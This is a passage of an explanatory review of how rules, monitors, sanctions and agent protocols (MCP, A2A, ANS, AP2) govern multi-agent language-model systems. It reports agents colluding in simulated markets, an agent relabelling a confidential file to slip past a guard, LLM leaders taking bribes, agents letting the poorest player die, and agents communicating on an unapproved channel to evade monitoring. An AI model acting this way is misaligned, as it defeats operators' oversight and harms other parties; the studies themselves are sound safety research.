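Hsing and colleagues' strongest evidence for agent-side motives comes from another test in the barter economy. They told two populations of 100 agents to exploit others. The untrained agents completed 21.6 per cent of their trades, and the trained ones 91.5 per cent. A trained motive can therefore persist despite a principal's instruction to drop it, at least when every agent has it. A principal who dislikes the result can still switch to another model.

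### Using both

Tewolde argues that designers of an open system can't assume every participant's agent has been given the same moral instruction, or will keep following it under strong pressure to earn more. That is a good reason to start with rules. But rules aren't enough, because mutual defection can remain stable even with a mediator available, and somebody still has to write the contract. In *Solipsistic Superintelligence is Unlikely to be Cooperative*, Trivedi, Jaques and colleagues (2026) want developers to design institutions along with the agents, because the outcome of an agent's actions depends on how others respond.

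Huang and colleagues found that contracts and prosocial motives can replace each other when a contract covers everything that matters, and add to each other when it does not. Suppose, for example, that an authority can fine a defector only half a point under the original payoffs. Defecting then gains half a point and still costs the partner 2, so the fine would not deter a selfish company. An agent would cooperate if it valued its partner's points at more than a quarter of its own, compared with more than half without the fine. Deterring a completely selfish agent would take a fine of more than 1 point.

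## Instructions and enforced rules tested on language-model agents

A fine can deter an agent even if nobody has inspected its motives, as long as something outside the agent collects it. Researchers call software that enforces rules from outside the agents an electronic institution, and Esteva and colleagues published a paper on specifying such institutions formally in 2001. Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues (2026) explain in *Institutional AI* that an electronic institution fixes the roles agents can play, the scenes in which they meet, the messages they may send and the steps from one scene to the next. It does not specify how each agent makes decisions. In an auction, for instance, the software could discard any bid that arrives before the auctioneer opens the lot. By 2004, a program called AMELI was enforcing rules like these. Rules about messages are easy to check because every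 message passes through the software, but violations are harder to detect where the software can observe only part of what happens.

Language models can read, so designers have the easier option of writing a rule into each agent's instructions without building any enforcement. Several experiments in 2026 compared instructions with enforcement, and their results at first look contradictory.

### A ban on collusion

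Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues put two firms, each run by a language model, in a simulated market for two products. Every round, each firm chose how much of each product to make, up to 100 units in total, and prices fell as total output rose. One firm could make product A for $40 a unit and product B for $50, while the other had the reverse costs. The firms could not message each other, but they saw the market's recent history and kept notes from round to round.

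Even without messages, the firms can collude by taking one product each. In this market, the price of a product is $100 minus $0.50 for each unit of it on sale. If the firms compete, each makes about 47 units of the product it can make more cheaply and 27 of the other, both products sell for about $63, and each firm earns about $1,444 a round. If each makes 60 units of its cheaper product and none of the other, both products sell for $70 and each firm earns $1,800 a round.

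The researchers compared three versions of the market. In the first, the firms were told only to maximise long-run profit. In the second, a written rule also banned them from coordinating output, dividing the market by product or holding back production to raise prices. The third version replaced the ban with monitoring and sanctions.

The monitor was an ordinary program with no language model. It checked each round's public results for signs of collusion, such as synchronised changes in output or one firm dominating a product. A firm that triggered the monitor received a warning first. If the pattern continued, the firm lost 35, then 75, then 100 per cent of its profit for the round, with a minimum fine of $200, and the program could eventually suspend it from the market. Two clean rounds earned a credit towards a lighter penalty. A public file set out the rules, and the program could impose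 only the penalties listed there. Each round, each firm received a notice with its own status and its rival's.

Each version ran 90 times, with GPT-5 Mini, Grok-4 Fast and Gemini 2.5 Flash playing against copies of themselves and against one another. The researchers scored each run from 0 (no evidence of collusion) to 4 (severe).

| | No rules | Written ban | Monitoring and sanctions |
|---|---|---|---|
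| Average score | 3.10 | 3.02 | 1.82 |
| Runs with strong or severe collusion | 71.1% | 68.9% | 24.4% |
| Runs with severe collusion | 50.0% | 44.4% | 5.6% |

Sanctions lowered the average score for every model and every pair of models. The written ban made little difference on average, but it lowered the score from 3.20 to 2.40 when Grok-4 Fast played against itself and raised it from 2.93 to 3.60 for GPT-5 Mini.

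Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues explain the effect of sanctions with a simple condition. A selfish firm should stop colluding if

pS ≥ Δπ

where p is the chance that the evidence triggers a sanction, S is the expected loss from the sanction and Δπ is the extra profit from colluding. In the example above, the extra profit is $356 a round. A fine of 35 per cent of $1,800 is $630, so it should deter a firm that expects to pay it in at least 56 per cent of rounds. At the 100 per cent rate, a 20 per cent chance is enough.

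But the threat alone was not enough. The program took action in 81 of the 90 runs and imposed 427 fines, nearly five per run. The notices may also have helped by advising firms to diversify across products and reporting their progress, feedback that the written ban did not give. Some of the improvement might therefore come from better and more frequent instructions. Testing the same notices without fines would show how much.

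### Market shares and prices

The score measures how much each firm specialises and how much one firm dominates each product, compared with the competitive benchmark. A run counts as severe if, for example, a firm makes more than about five times as much of one product as of the other. A severe score shows that the firms have divided the market, but not that buyers pay more.

In the study this experiment set out to replicate, one firm often settled at about 80 units of a product and the other at about 5. With 85 units on sale, the price would be $57.50, below the competitive price of about $63, and the firms would earn slightly less than they would by competing. Some outcomes scored as severe collusion could therefore be two firms overproducing the products they make cheaply.

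Low prices would not settle the question either. *Is Anyone Enforcing the Cartel?* (2026) points out that collusion depends on how agents would react to a rival that undercuts them, which prices alone cannot show. Another weakness is that the monitor and the score share some measures, so firms that learned to stay below the monitor's thresholds would also score well. Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues acknowledge that agents might game fixed thresholds.

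*Mitigating Emergent Collusion in LLM Pricing Agents* (Garra, 2026) is the closest independent test of warnings against penalties. Two sellers, both using DeepSeek-V3.1, set prices for 300 rounds. On a scale where 0 is the competitive price and 1 is the price a monopolist would charge, their prices averaged 0.569 without regulation, 0.242 with a warning that the market was being monitored, and 0.080 with financial penalties that grew with the size and duration of the overcharging. The penalized sellers saw only that their profits were lower, and Garra found no clear sign in their notes that they had noticed a regulator. Penalties can therefore work on agents that have never read the rule. Each condition had only seven runs, so the exact figures are uncertain.

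Changing the description of the sellers' goal had an even larger effect. Garra told the sellers above to avoid actions that would undermine profitability. Other sellers were told to explore, including with risky or aggressive prices, and reminded that undercutting a competitor usually sells more. Without any regulation, these sellers averaged −0.166, slightly below the competitive price. Their prices were lower than with either the warning or the penalties, even though their instructions did not mention collusion.

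Keppo, Li and colleagues (2026), in *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion*, found that an explicit instruction to avoid collusion could push prices below the competitive level. They used GPT-5-mini, the model whose score had risen under the written ban. Two sellers with long time horizons charged 57 per cent more than the competitive price. When their instructions also said to avoid collusion, without saying how, they charged 29 per cent less than the competitive price and barely covered their costs. The researchers ran each condition only five times.

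An instruction can therefore change prices a great deal, but its effect is hard to predict. Keppo and colleagues add that firms may have no incentive to give their agents such an instruction, and that a regulator may be unable to check whether they have. A marketplace can impose a penalty without the firms' cooperation.

### A file that must stay inside the company

In *Multi-Agent AI Safety as an Institutional Design Problem*, Abdullah X (2026) tested instructions and enforcement on a more clear-cut choice. A planning agent at a company, Alpha, has a confidential file and needs a specialist to work on it. It can use a specialist inside Alpha or send the file to one at another company, Beta. Sending the file to Beta is worth 10 points, but Alpha forbids this unless the agent first gets approval or, for some files, uses an authorised process to remove the sensitive content. With approval,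 sending it is worth 9 points. Using the specialist inside Alpha is worth 10, 8, 5 or 2 points, depending on the scenario.

Abdullah X compared six sets of rules. Three consisted only of instructions, and two used hard enforcement, in which a program called a guard checks each action and blocks any it classifies as forbidden. Abdullah X tested each set in 96 scenarios with each of four models (Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, Mistral Small 4, GPT-4.1 Mini and DeepSeek V3.2), for a total of 384 episodes per set.

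| Rules | Episodes with a violation | Tasks completed without a violation |
|---|---|---|
| None | 46 | 332 |
| Brief instruction | 27 | 349 |
| Detailed instruction | 0 | 365 |
| Detailed instruction plus the file's original permission | 7 | 359 |
| Guard that checks the file's current label | 22 | 358 |
| Guard that checks the file's original permission | 0 | 367 |

With no rules, the share of episodes with violations rose from zero to 20.8 per cent when the internal route's value fell from 10 points to 2. The detailed instruction and the better guard both removed this effect. Adding the file's original permission to the detailed instruction did not help. Seven violations occurred with that addition, so more information does not always make an instruction safer.

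All 22 violations under the weaker guard came from the 96 episodes in which an ordinary step, such as relabelling, could change a file's label from forbidden to allowed. In one of them, DeepSeek V3.2 noted that the current policy blocked the more valuable route, relabelled the file and then sent it to Beta. The guard let the file through, as designed, because it relied on a label that the agent could change. The better guard checked the original permission and any later approval. DeepSeek committed 18 of the 22 violations and Mistral the other 4, while the remaining two models never used the loophole.

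These figures do not show that instructions are better than guards, because the agents were also given different information. The detailed instruction warned agents that relabelling a file does not lift a restriction. Agents under the weaker guard got no such warning and were told that the guard checked the visible policy. Abdullah X therefore treats each row of the table as a combination of what agents were told and what was enforced.

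The experiment also has little interaction between agents. The specialists never act, because the simulation marks the task as complete once the planning agent hands the file to one of them. The experiment therefore can't show whether Beta's agent could talk Alpha's agent into a transfer, or whether a restriction would still hold after a series of handovers.

### Not trying and being stopped

No agent broke the policy under either the detailed instruction or the better guard. Agents with the detailed instruction never attempted a forbidden transfer. Agents under the better guard attempted one in 51 of 384 episodes, and the guard blocked every attempt. Agents without rules broke the policy in 46 episodes, so the guard did not seem to discourage attempts. Attempts had little downside, because a blocked agent could choose another action, and in 44 of the 51 episodes it finished the task properly.

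The difference matters when the guard fails. Agents that never attempt a forbidden transfer would still cause no violations. Agents that attempt forbidden transfers at this rate would cause a violation about once in 750 episodes if a fault let through 1 forbidden transfer in 100, and in about 13 per cent of episodes if the guard went offline.

It is harder to be sure that an agent will never attempt a violation. Abdullah X found no violations in 384 episodes, but the true rate in the tested situations could still be up to about 1 per cent. In a separate test with differently worded tasks, agents with the detailed instruction committed violations in 1.7 per cent of episodes, while the better guard still allowed none. The guard's code prevents violations whichever model is used, provided that its record is correct and every transfer passes through it.

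A guard also records attempted violations, so an operator can see that an agent is ignoring its instructions before any harm occurs. If an agent has only instructions, someone has to review what it did to check whether it followed them.

None of the six sets combined the detailed instruction with the better guard. The combination would probably leave the guard with few attempts to block, and the guard could catch an agent that misread the instruction. But if someone gave the file the wrong permission at the start, an agent that followed its instructions and a guard that checked the original record would both allow the transfer.

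### Why one instruction worked and the other did not

In the file experiment, an agent that obeyed never had to give up more than a tenth of its reward, because approval was always available and was worth 9 points out of 10. In the market example, a firm that stopped dividing the market would lose about a fifth of its profit, and its main goal was to maximise profit. Even the written ban included an instruction to choose the quantities that would maximise the firm's own profit.

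The firms also faced the same temptation every round, and before each decision they saw their own notes on what had been profitable. An agent with a confidential file had at most six actions before the episode ended.

The two instructions also differed in wording. The detailed instruction listed steps that do not lift a restriction, such as summarising, translating and relabelling, and directed the agent to use the internal route or ask for approval. Agents given only a brief instruction broke the rule in 27 episodes. The market ban described forbidden patterns but did not specify how much of each product a firm could safely make. A firm that mostly makes the product that costs it less to make may be dividing the market or just using its cost advantage, and the ban did not give the firm a way to distinguish the two.

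The two experiments also measured different things. Sending a file is one action by one agent, and a program can check whether the policy allowed it. Market concentration depends on both firms, so a firm that tries to obey can still end up in a run that counts as collusion.

Keppo and colleagues' sellers obeyed even though they were pursuing long-run profit over hundreds of rounds, so strong incentives and repetition don't always override an instruction. The instruction's clarity may matter more. A seller that wants to avoid colluding on price can charge less, but a firm that chooses quantities of two products has no equally obvious move. This explanation fits the results, but no experiment has tested it by varying an instruction's clarity within the same market.

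### Who bears the loss

Groups of agents also need rules for what happens when they fail together. If a team misses a target, for example, its operator might cut every agent's computing budget or shut one agent down. In *Institutional Red-Teaming*, Chen (2026) tested how such rules affect the agents' behaviour.

In Chen's game, three agents hold a total of 12 units of resources, usually in unequal amounts, and have three rounds to pay a required amount into a common fund. Their instructions are to survive and become the richest. Together they always have enough to fill the fund, but each agent keeps more if the others pay. If the fund is still short after a round, a rule decides who drops out, which Chen counts as a death.

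Suppose three agents have 1, 5 and 6 units of money and must raise 10 in total. The two richer agents have enough to do this without the poorest. But if the rule removes the poorest agent after a failed round, they can pay nothing until that agent is gone and then raise the money.

Chen ran 33,924 games with seven models, covering every way to divide the 12 units and every target from 1 to 12. The versions differed only in the rule. The table shows the average share of agents that died under each rule.

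| Model | Nobody until the end, then everyone | One at random | One chosen by vote | The poorest | The richest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 41% | 16% | 18% | 48% | 9% |
| GPT-5.1 | 23% | 40% | 76% | 71% | 37% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 0% | 15% | 32% | 34% | 30% |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 0% | 13% | 13% | 16% | 29% |
| GPT-4.1 nano | 0% | 9% | 8% | 15% | 22% |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 0% | 18% | 35% | 19% | 42% |
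| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0% | 21% | 47% | 46% | 58% |

Depending on the model, the death rate was 22 to 58 percentage points higher under the most dangerous rule than under the safest. The rule that all agents share one fate was safest for six of the seven models, and five of them had almost no deaths under it. But Gemini 3 Pro was much safer under the rule that put the richest agent at risk, which was the most dangerous rule for four other models. If an operator chose that rule after testing only Gemini 3 Pro and then switched to Claude Haiku 4.5, the death rate would rise from 9 to 58 per cent.

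Removing the poorest agent was not clearly the safest rule for any model or starting position. Under this rule, a poorest agent died in 30 to 87 per cent of games, depending on the model.

The game is much simpler than a real deployment. It has only three agents, which cannot talk to one another, and no penalty milder than removal. When Chen gave GPT-5.1 a cooperative goal instead of a competitive one, the poorest agent's deaths under this rule fell from 87 to 68 per cent of games, but the rule remained more dangerous than removing the richest agent.

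### Information in the rules

Chen then tested whether agents target the poorest agent because the rules identify it as the one that will lose. In one-round games with GPT-5.1, the poorest agent died in 81 per cent of games when the rules included a sentence identifying it. Without that sentence, and with the same payoffs, it died in 22 per cent of games, and average contributions rose from 29 to 129 per cent of the amount needed.

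Chen concludes that naming the target causes the targeting. But the sentence also contains information an agent needs to exploit the rule. An agent that doesn't know who will lose has good reason to help pay, since it might lose itself. The result may therefore depend more on what the agents know than on the name itself.

Hiding the target worked less well in longer games. Over three rounds, the poorest agent died in 65 per cent of games even when the rules did not name it, because agents saw who dropped out first and worked out the rule. Under the rule against the richest agent, hiding the target raised deaths by 29 percentage points, as a rich agent may pay to save itself if it knows it is at risk.

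Abdullah X found a smaller effect of the same kind in a second experiment, in which four agents did act separately. Each requested a share of 100 units of computing power, with a limit of 30 units per agent. When the rules stated the limit, more agents that needed less than 30 asked for exactly 30. Among agents told to maximise everyone's welfare, the number rose from 2 to 16 out of 256. Adding a sentence that told agents to request only what they needed reduced the number to zero.

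In the same experiment, with no limit on requests, GPT-4.1 Mini agents that each pursued their own payoff achieved 99.7 per cent of the possible value. When their goal was everyone's welfare, they achieved only 82.5 per cent, because some agents requested enough for the whole group instead of just themselves. Abdullah X noticed this after the main analysis and treats it as a hypothesis to test further.

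### A leader who takes bribes

The market monitor and the file guards were ordinary programs, so no agent could bribe or persuade them. In *When Transparency Backfires*, Baltaji and Varshney (2026) studied what happens when the enforcer is a language model with something to gain.

Baltaji and Varshney ran 4,320 games with two 2026 models, GPT-5.6 Luna and Claude Haiku 5.5, using only one model in each group. Each game has five players and 15 rounds. In each round, every player receives 10 points and can put some into a common pool. In one version, each point in the pool pays half a point to every player, so contributing a point leaves the contributor half a point worse off but the group as a whole 1.5 points better off. One player is the leader and can fine the others for contributing too little. In some versions, players can also send the leader private payments.

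GPT-5.6 Luna leaders fined players less if they offered them money. When leaders pursued only their own earnings, players who contributed nothing were fined an average of 7.7 points if they made no offer and 1.8 if they did. Instructing leaders to put the group's earnings first lowered these fines but did not make the leaders impartial, since an offer still reduced the average fine from 2.3 to 0.7. Claude Haiku 5.5 players seldom offered bribes, but their leaders often imposed fines that cost the group more than the extra contributions were worth.

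Baltaji and Varshney tested transparency, a common remedy for corruption, by showing all players the past contributions, offers to the leader, the leader's responses and the fines. In some games they added a saboteur, a scripted player who contributed nothing and offered the leader one point every round. The table shows how transparency changed the group's earnings.

| Leader's instructions | GPT-5.6 Luna, no saboteur | GPT-5.6 Luna, saboteur | Claude Haiku 5.5, no saboteur | Claude Haiku 5.5, saboteur |
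|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximise own earnings | −7.3% | −15.2% | +3.7% | −4.5% |
| Also maximise the group's earnings | −1.5% | −12.4% | +0.8% | −6.1% |
| Put the group's earnings first | −2.0% | −3.5% | +9.1% | −8.6% |

Changes of less than 4 per cent could be due to chance. Publication clearly helped in one case, when Claude Haiku 5.5 leaders put the group first and there was no saboteur. With a saboteur, publication clearly reduced earnings in five of the six cases.

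Players in the GPT-5.6 Luna groups probably learned from publication that bribery worked. When there was a saboteur, publication increased the other players' offers to the leader at least ninefold. Claude Haiku 5.5 players still offered almost nothing. Under some leaders, though, they contributed less once they could see that one player never paid, even though the leader fined that player.

Publication also gave the players no power to replace a corrupt leader. Baltaji and Varshney mention other experiments in which elections improved the group's results. Because Baltaji and Varshney released all the information at once, they cannot say whether the damage came from seeing the free rider or from seeing the leader's leniency. If a platform published fines but not contributions, the effect might be different.

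These results are compatible with the success of public sanctions in the simulated market. The two firms there could see each other's penalties, and they could also see that a program applied the same rules to both. Publishing an enforcer's record makes the threat of a fine more believable if the enforcer is consistent, but if it is corrupt, the record shows everybody how to avoid the fine.

Another option is to spread enforcement among the agents. Ye and Steinhardt (2026), in *Norm Enforcement for AI Agents*, let competing agents report violations, gave more weight to reporters with a good record, and removed offenders from the platform. This avoids relying on one leader, but an agent can gain by falsely accusing a competitor. Ye and Steinhardt suggest that future systems could treat a report against a direct rival with more suspicion than one against a distant agent.

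### When the model changes

Most of these experiments used models that are no longer current. The market study used small, fast models from 2025, and Chen's oldest model, Claude 3.5 Haiku, dates from 2024. Only Baltaji and Varshney's main results come entirely from models released in 2026, and none of the experiments used the most capable models available at the end of that year.

Newer models may follow instructions more reliably, but they may also be better at finding ways around a rule. In Chen's game, GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3 Pro were among the most capable models. Under the rule against the poorest, a poorest agent died in 86 per cent of GPT-5.1's games and 87 per cent of Gemini 3 Pro's, compared with 30 per cent of GPT-4.1 nano's. Abdullah X also ran the hardest file scenarios with three more expensive models. Under the guard that trusted the file's label, Claude Sonnet 4.5 committed violations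 in 25 per cent of episodes, although the cheaper GPT-4.1 Mini had committed none in the main experiment. The detailed instruction and the better guard again allowed no violations.

The better guard is the easiest of these safeguards to carry over to a new model, because it blocks forbidden transfers regardless of why the model attempts them. The effects of instructions, fines and published records depend on how a model responds to them, so Chen recommends retesting a rule whenever the model, prompt, resources or rule changes. A company can do this for its own agents, but the operator of a shared platform may not know when a participant has switched models unless participants have to report it.

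## What current AI agent standards do and leave undone

A marketplace can fine an agent, or react when its model changes, only if it knows which agent it is dealing with and who is responsible for it. Better training does not provide that information. In *Infrastructure for AI Agents*, Chan, Wei and colleagues (2025) therefore call for "agent infrastructure", meaning technical systems and shared protocols outside the agents that shape how they interact with each other and the rest of the world. They compare it to the traffic lights, roundabouts and speed cameras that influence what happens when drivers meet, as distinct from the training that improves each driver.

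Chan and colleagues describe three functions for this infrastructure. The first is attribution, which links an agent to the person or company behind it and lets others check claims about it, such as which tools it can use. The second is shaping interactions, for example through common message formats, ways to enforce agreements, and controls that let a person step in. The third is response, which means reporting incidents and undoing harmful actions. A company can benefit from an undo mechanism that nobody else has, but a message format is useful only when both sides adopt it.

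*Distributional AGI Safety* (Tomašev et al., 2025) considers the possibility that general intelligence will first appear in a network of agents that have complementary skills but are not generally intelligent individually. Aligning each agent would then not be enough, so the paper proposes confining agents to controlled markets with audits, reputations and human oversight.

Companies have since built much of the first function and part of the second, but very little that detects or settles conflicts between agents.

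### Five standards

The Model Context Protocol (MCP), which Anthropic created, connects an agent to tools, such as a program that queries a database. The agent's software requests a list of tools from a server, calls one, and receives a result or an error message. MCP's *Tools* (2026) requires the server to check inputs, control access and limit how often clients call it.

Agent2Agent (A2A), which Google published in April 2025, lets one agent delegate work to another. The agent offering services publishes an Agent Card, a file that describes the agent's skills, web address and how to log in. A2A lets the two agents work together without revealing their plans, memory or tools to each other.

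The Agent Name Service (ANS) ties an agent's name to an internet domain. *Agent Name Service v2 (ANS)* (Narajala, Huang and colleagues, 2026) describes a design in which a registration authority confirms that the applicant controls the domain, issues digital certificates, and records the registration in a log that nobody can later rewrite.

Agentic Resource Discovery (ARD) works like a search engine for agents and tools. The *ARD Specification* (Bu, Guha and Smith, 2026) explains that language models currently choose tools by reading every description, which becomes impractical with thousands of tools. Under ARD, publishers describe their agents on their own domains, and separate search services index the descriptions.

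Google's Agent Payments Protocol (AP2), launched in September 2025, lets users give agents permission to pay. A user signs a digital "mandate" that either approves a specific purchase or sets conditions, such as a price limit, under which the agent may buy something later.

### One order from start to finish

Suppose a warehouse's agent has to hire a haulier to collect 200 boxes by Friday for no more than £400. It sends a description of the job to an ARD search service, which returns several hauliers' agents.

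The warehouse's agent picks a haulier's agent and uses ANS to check that it holds the key registered to the haulier's domain and that the registration is current. This shows that the agent belongs to whoever controls the domain, but not that they own a lorry.

The warehouse's agent then sends the job through A2A. The haulier's agent must authenticate the request, and it creates a task with its own identifier. The task moves through stages such as "submitted", "working" and "completed". If the haulier's agent needs approval, it can pause the task and ask the warehouse's agent, which can pass the question to a person. The warehouse's agent can also ask to cancel the task, but the specification does not guarantee that it will be cancelled.

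The haulier's agent books a lorry by calling its company's scheduling database through MCP, and the warehouse's agent sees none of this. Ghumare (2026) notes in *A2A v1.0* that A2A does not describe what an agent does inside its own process. The scheduling tool may be labelled destructive, and a post on the Model Context Protocol's blog (2026) suggests that such a label could trigger a request for human confirmation. But MCP only recommends keeping a person involved, and under its rules clients should not trust a tool's labels unless they trust the server.

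The warehouse's agent pays under a mandate with a £400 limit. If the haulier later claims £600, the mandate is evidence of what the user approved.

Each company keeps its own records of the job. The latest version of MCP, described in the protocol's *Key Changes* (2026), is phasing out its built-in logging in favour of outside tools such as OpenTelemetry, a system for monitoring software. It also sets out how to attach a common tracking number to related requests, so that investigators could match records from different companies if both had kept them and handed them over. The ANS log would not supply missing records, because it covers events in an agent's registration, not its deliveries or database edits.

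### What is missing

| Job | MCP | A2A | ANS | ARD | AP2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Identity | Names that each side supplies | Agent Card, with optional signature | Name tied to a domain, with certificates | Ties an entry to its publisher | User's signature |
| Discovery | Lists a server's tools | Card at a fixed web address or in a registry | Finds agents by name | Searches across services | None |
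| Permission | Server controls access | Each server sets its own policy | Left to applications | None | Signed limits on purchases |
| Declaring plans | None | None required | None | None | Only the intended purchase |
| Detecting conflicts | Optional notices that data has changed | None | None | None | None |
| Choosing who yields | None | None | None | None | None |
| Sanction | None | None | None | None | None |

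The upper rows are fairly full because they cover what two agents need to do business with each other, while the lower rows concern agents that may never contact each other. Two hauliers' agents could follow every standard in the table and still send lorries to the same loading bay at the same time. A2A would not reveal the clash even if both had accepted jobs from the warehouse through the same agent, because a client can list only the tasks it has permission to see.

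Drone operators avoid this problem by registering their flight plans in the same format. AI agents edit files, book rooms and place orders, and no common format describes all of these actions. A shared format is more realistic for one kind of resource at a time, such as loading bays. A2A and MCP both allow extensions, so an industry could add such a format without replacing either standard.

These standards lack sanctions partly because they only define messages and records. A server can refuse an agent's requests, but it has no standard way to find out whether the agent has broken a rule elsewhere. The incident reports that Chan and colleagues propose would help, although someone would have to check whether they were true.

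### The warehouse database again

None of the five standards would by itself have prevented the two agents from changing a stock of 10 to 15 instead of 12. Both agents had permission to edit the record, and verifying their identities would not have changed the result. If they reached the database through MCP, the server could accept both edits and still comply with the specification.

The owner of the database can prevent the error by designing the tool to require that each edit include the version number of the record the agent read. Suppose both agents read 10 at version 41. The first writes 7, and the record becomes version 42. When the second tries to write 15 using version 41, the server returns an error with the new figure. The second agent then adds its 5 returned units to 7 and writes 12. MCP provides a standard way to send an error that a language model can read and act on, but the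 rule that prevents the mistake is part of the database.

A simpler tool would accept changes instead of totals, so one agent would send "minus 3" and the other "plus 5". If the database applies them one after the other, the stock reaches 12 in either order. But since July 2026, an MCP client whose connection breaks during a call has had to send the call again as a new request. If the server had already subtracted 3 before the connection broke, it could subtract 3 again, leaving the stock at 9. The tool therefore also needs a way to recognise a repeated call. The version-number design already has one, because the repeated edit would carry an old version number.

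MCP can also notify an agent when data it subscribes to has changed. This would often alert the second agent in time, but it would not stop an edit already on its way. Servers must now also state how long a client may reuse data it has read, which could make the problem worse. If a server set this limit to five minutes for a stock record, an agent could keep using the old figure of 10 for up to five minutes after a sale. Live stock figures need a limit close to zero.

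Finally, a server could let an agent open a database transaction and give it a reference number, called a handle, to use in later calls. If the transaction locked the record, no other agent could change it until the transaction ended. The server would need to make handles expire quickly, or an agent that stopped halfway would leave the record locked. MCP's guidance mentions transactions as a possible use of handles, but the protocol treats a handle as ordinary text and has no rules about locks.

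### Standards bodies

The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which maintains many of the internet's basic protocols, has two relevant groups. Flanagan (2026), in *W3C, IETF, and the Emerging Shape of AI Standards*, explains that one is writing a standard way for publishers to state whether AI systems may use their content. The standard does not cover enforcement or checks on compliance. The other, Web Bot Auth, is working on cryptographic proof of identity for automated visitors to websites. Flanagan found less overlap between the IETF's work and that of the W3C, which standardises web technology, than their descriptions might suggest.

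A W3C community group has been working since 2025 on protocols that let agents find and identify each other. Community groups can publish proposals but not official W3C standards. NIST, the US federal standards agency, began an AI Agent Standards Initiative in February 2026 that covers agent security and identity, among other subjects. Much of this work again addresses the upper rows of the table.

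The specifications for the newer standards are at an early stage. ARD's August 2026 version is a proposal. The Agent Name Service's *Verifiable identity for AI agents* describes the published ANS specifications as drafts. The version that Narajala and colleagues submitted to the IETF in April 2026 was due to expire in October unless they renewed it. A2A is further along, as its developers froze version 1.0 in March 2026.

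### How widely companies use them

MCP has the strongest evidence of use. Anthropic's *Bringing MCP 2026-07-28 to Claude* (2026) put downloads of MCP's software kits at over 400 million a month, four times the number at the start of the year. There are fewer users than downloads, because automated systems often download the same package every time they rebuild a program. But growth on that scale would be hard to explain without a lot of real use.

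The usual figure for A2A adoption, from the Linux Foundation's *A2A Protocol Surpasses 150 Organizations, Lands in Major Cloud Platforms* (2026), counts organisations that support the standard. This is a weaker measure than use, because a company can support a standard without sending much work through it. The announcement also reports production use in several industries, though it comes from the body that hosted the project.

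*Mapping the Agentic AI Protocol Stack* (Edwards, 2026) compared protocols by downloads, programming activity and popularity on the code-sharing site GitHub as of 19 November 2026. The most heavily announced protocols were often not the most used. Developers had largely settled on MCP for tools and A2A for communication, but they had no clear favourite for proving an agent's identity or whom it acts for. Cloudflare's version of Web Bot Auth, the most downloaded identity system, can establish which agent is visiting a website, but not who sent it or what that person authorised. Edwards runs companies that sell identity technology and so has an interest in calling identity unsettled, but the draft status of ANS also suggests that it is.

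None of these figures measures safety. Finding out whether the standards prevent harm would require counting how often agents from different companies interfere with each other, with and without a shared layer. The drone companies near Dallas at least published a count of conflicts, but no comparison.

### Misleading entries

An authentic registry entry can still contain false claims. A2A lets providers sign their Agent Cards, and a valid signature shows that the provider issued the card and that nobody has altered it since. But a haulier could sign a card advertising refrigerated lorries it doesn't have. Ghumare compares the examples in an agent's list of skills to product copy, because other agents read them when deciding where to send work. That gives providers a reason to exaggerate. If search services rank agents by past use, providers will also have a reason to fake customers, as some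 sellers on shopping sites do.

Impersonation is easier to prevent, but only partly. An attacker without the haulier's key cannot pass an ANS check for the haulier's domain, but can register a domain that differs by one letter and pass every check for that domain. People already mistake lookalike websites for real ones, and an agent that finds suppliers through a search service may have no earlier dealings to compare against. MCP server names offer even less protection because two servers can have the same name.

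ANS also only partly solves the problem of participants secretly switching models. Each name includes a version number, so an owner who releases a new version needs a new certificate. But an owner who replaced the model and kept the old version number would still hold a valid certificate. Certification as Chan and colleagues describe it would go further by covering an agent's properties and behaviour. Someone would have to repeat it after each change, and others would have to trust whoever did the testing.

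### Rival standards

*The protocol proliferation problem* (Branscombe, 2026) lists several other agent protocols, including three with the initials ACP. One of those three, from IBM, has merged into A2A. Versions of the same standard can also be incompatible. A program written for A2A version 0.3 receives an error from an agent that supports only version 1.0. The error is inconvenient but fairly safe, because the two agents do not go on to transact with each other.

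It is more dangerous when both agents work normally but coordinate through different systems. Suppose half the hauliers register their loading times with one service and half with another, and the services do not exchange data. Two lorries can then arrive at the same bay at the same time without either service detecting a clash beforehand. If hauliers meet at random, both will have registered with the same service only half the time. With three services holding 60, 30 and 10 per cent of hauliers, this falls to 46 per cent (0.6² + 0.3² + 0.1²).

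Competing services therefore have to exchange plans, or the owner of the bay has to require everyone to use the same service. The owner is well placed to do this because every lorry has to use the bay's gate. Airspace and public roads have no such owner, which is one reason states regulate them.

### Agents that use another channel

An approved channel shows only the messages that agents send through it. In August 2026 the evaluator METR reported that AI agents meant to work in isolation during an OpenAI evaluation had communicated on an unapproved message board. An operator who checked only the approved channels could have concluded that the agents were working alone.

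Better message standards would not solve this. The operator has to control what the agents can reach, including any files and databases where they could leave each other messages. A company can do this on its own computers but not for another company's agents, and it can't easily find messages hidden in ordinary text. Reid and colleagues list such hidden coordination among the ways agents might evade monitoring.

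### Who runs the layer and who pays

The Agentic AI Foundation, part of the Linux Foundation, has hosted both MCP and A2A since August 2026. Axios' *Google-backed agentic A2A protocol gets a new home* (2026) described A2A's move as a possible step towards letting businesses combine agents and tools without building custom connections. The foundation has 247 member organisations in several tiers, and Alibaba, Visa and Wells Fargo are among the latest to join, according to the Linux Foundation's *Agentic AI Foundation Welcomes 57 New Members* (2026).

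The foundation maintains the text of the standard and some of the software, but each company runs its own servers and decides whom to admit. According to the 2025 version of MCP, the protocol cannot enforce its security principles "at the protocol level," and developers should build consent and access controls themselves.

Registries need operators. GoDaddy, which sells internet domain names, runs a registry for ANS. A domain seller already has the systems to check who controls a domain name, but it also gains from a standard that requires every agent to have one. Branscombe points out that whoever controls how agents find services can influence which services they find. A search provider could favour its own agents or those that pay for a better position.

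Funding may explain the empty rows in the table. A company will pay to have its agent found or to receive money through it. Conflict detection benefits everyone who uses a resource, including those who contribute nothing, so each company has a reason to let others pay. A resource owner can include the cost in the price of access, as the warehouse could with a small charge for each loading slot. On the open internet, public funding or compulsory fees may be the only ways to pay for conflict detection.

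### Who is liable

An AI agent is not a legal entity, so any liability has to fall on people or companies. Chan and colleagues suggest that the user need not bear all of it. A manager who reviews the agent's work or the user's employer might bear part, and an insurer could take some on by contract. They also suggest that a link between an agent and its principal could be evidence that the agent made a contract on the principal's behalf.

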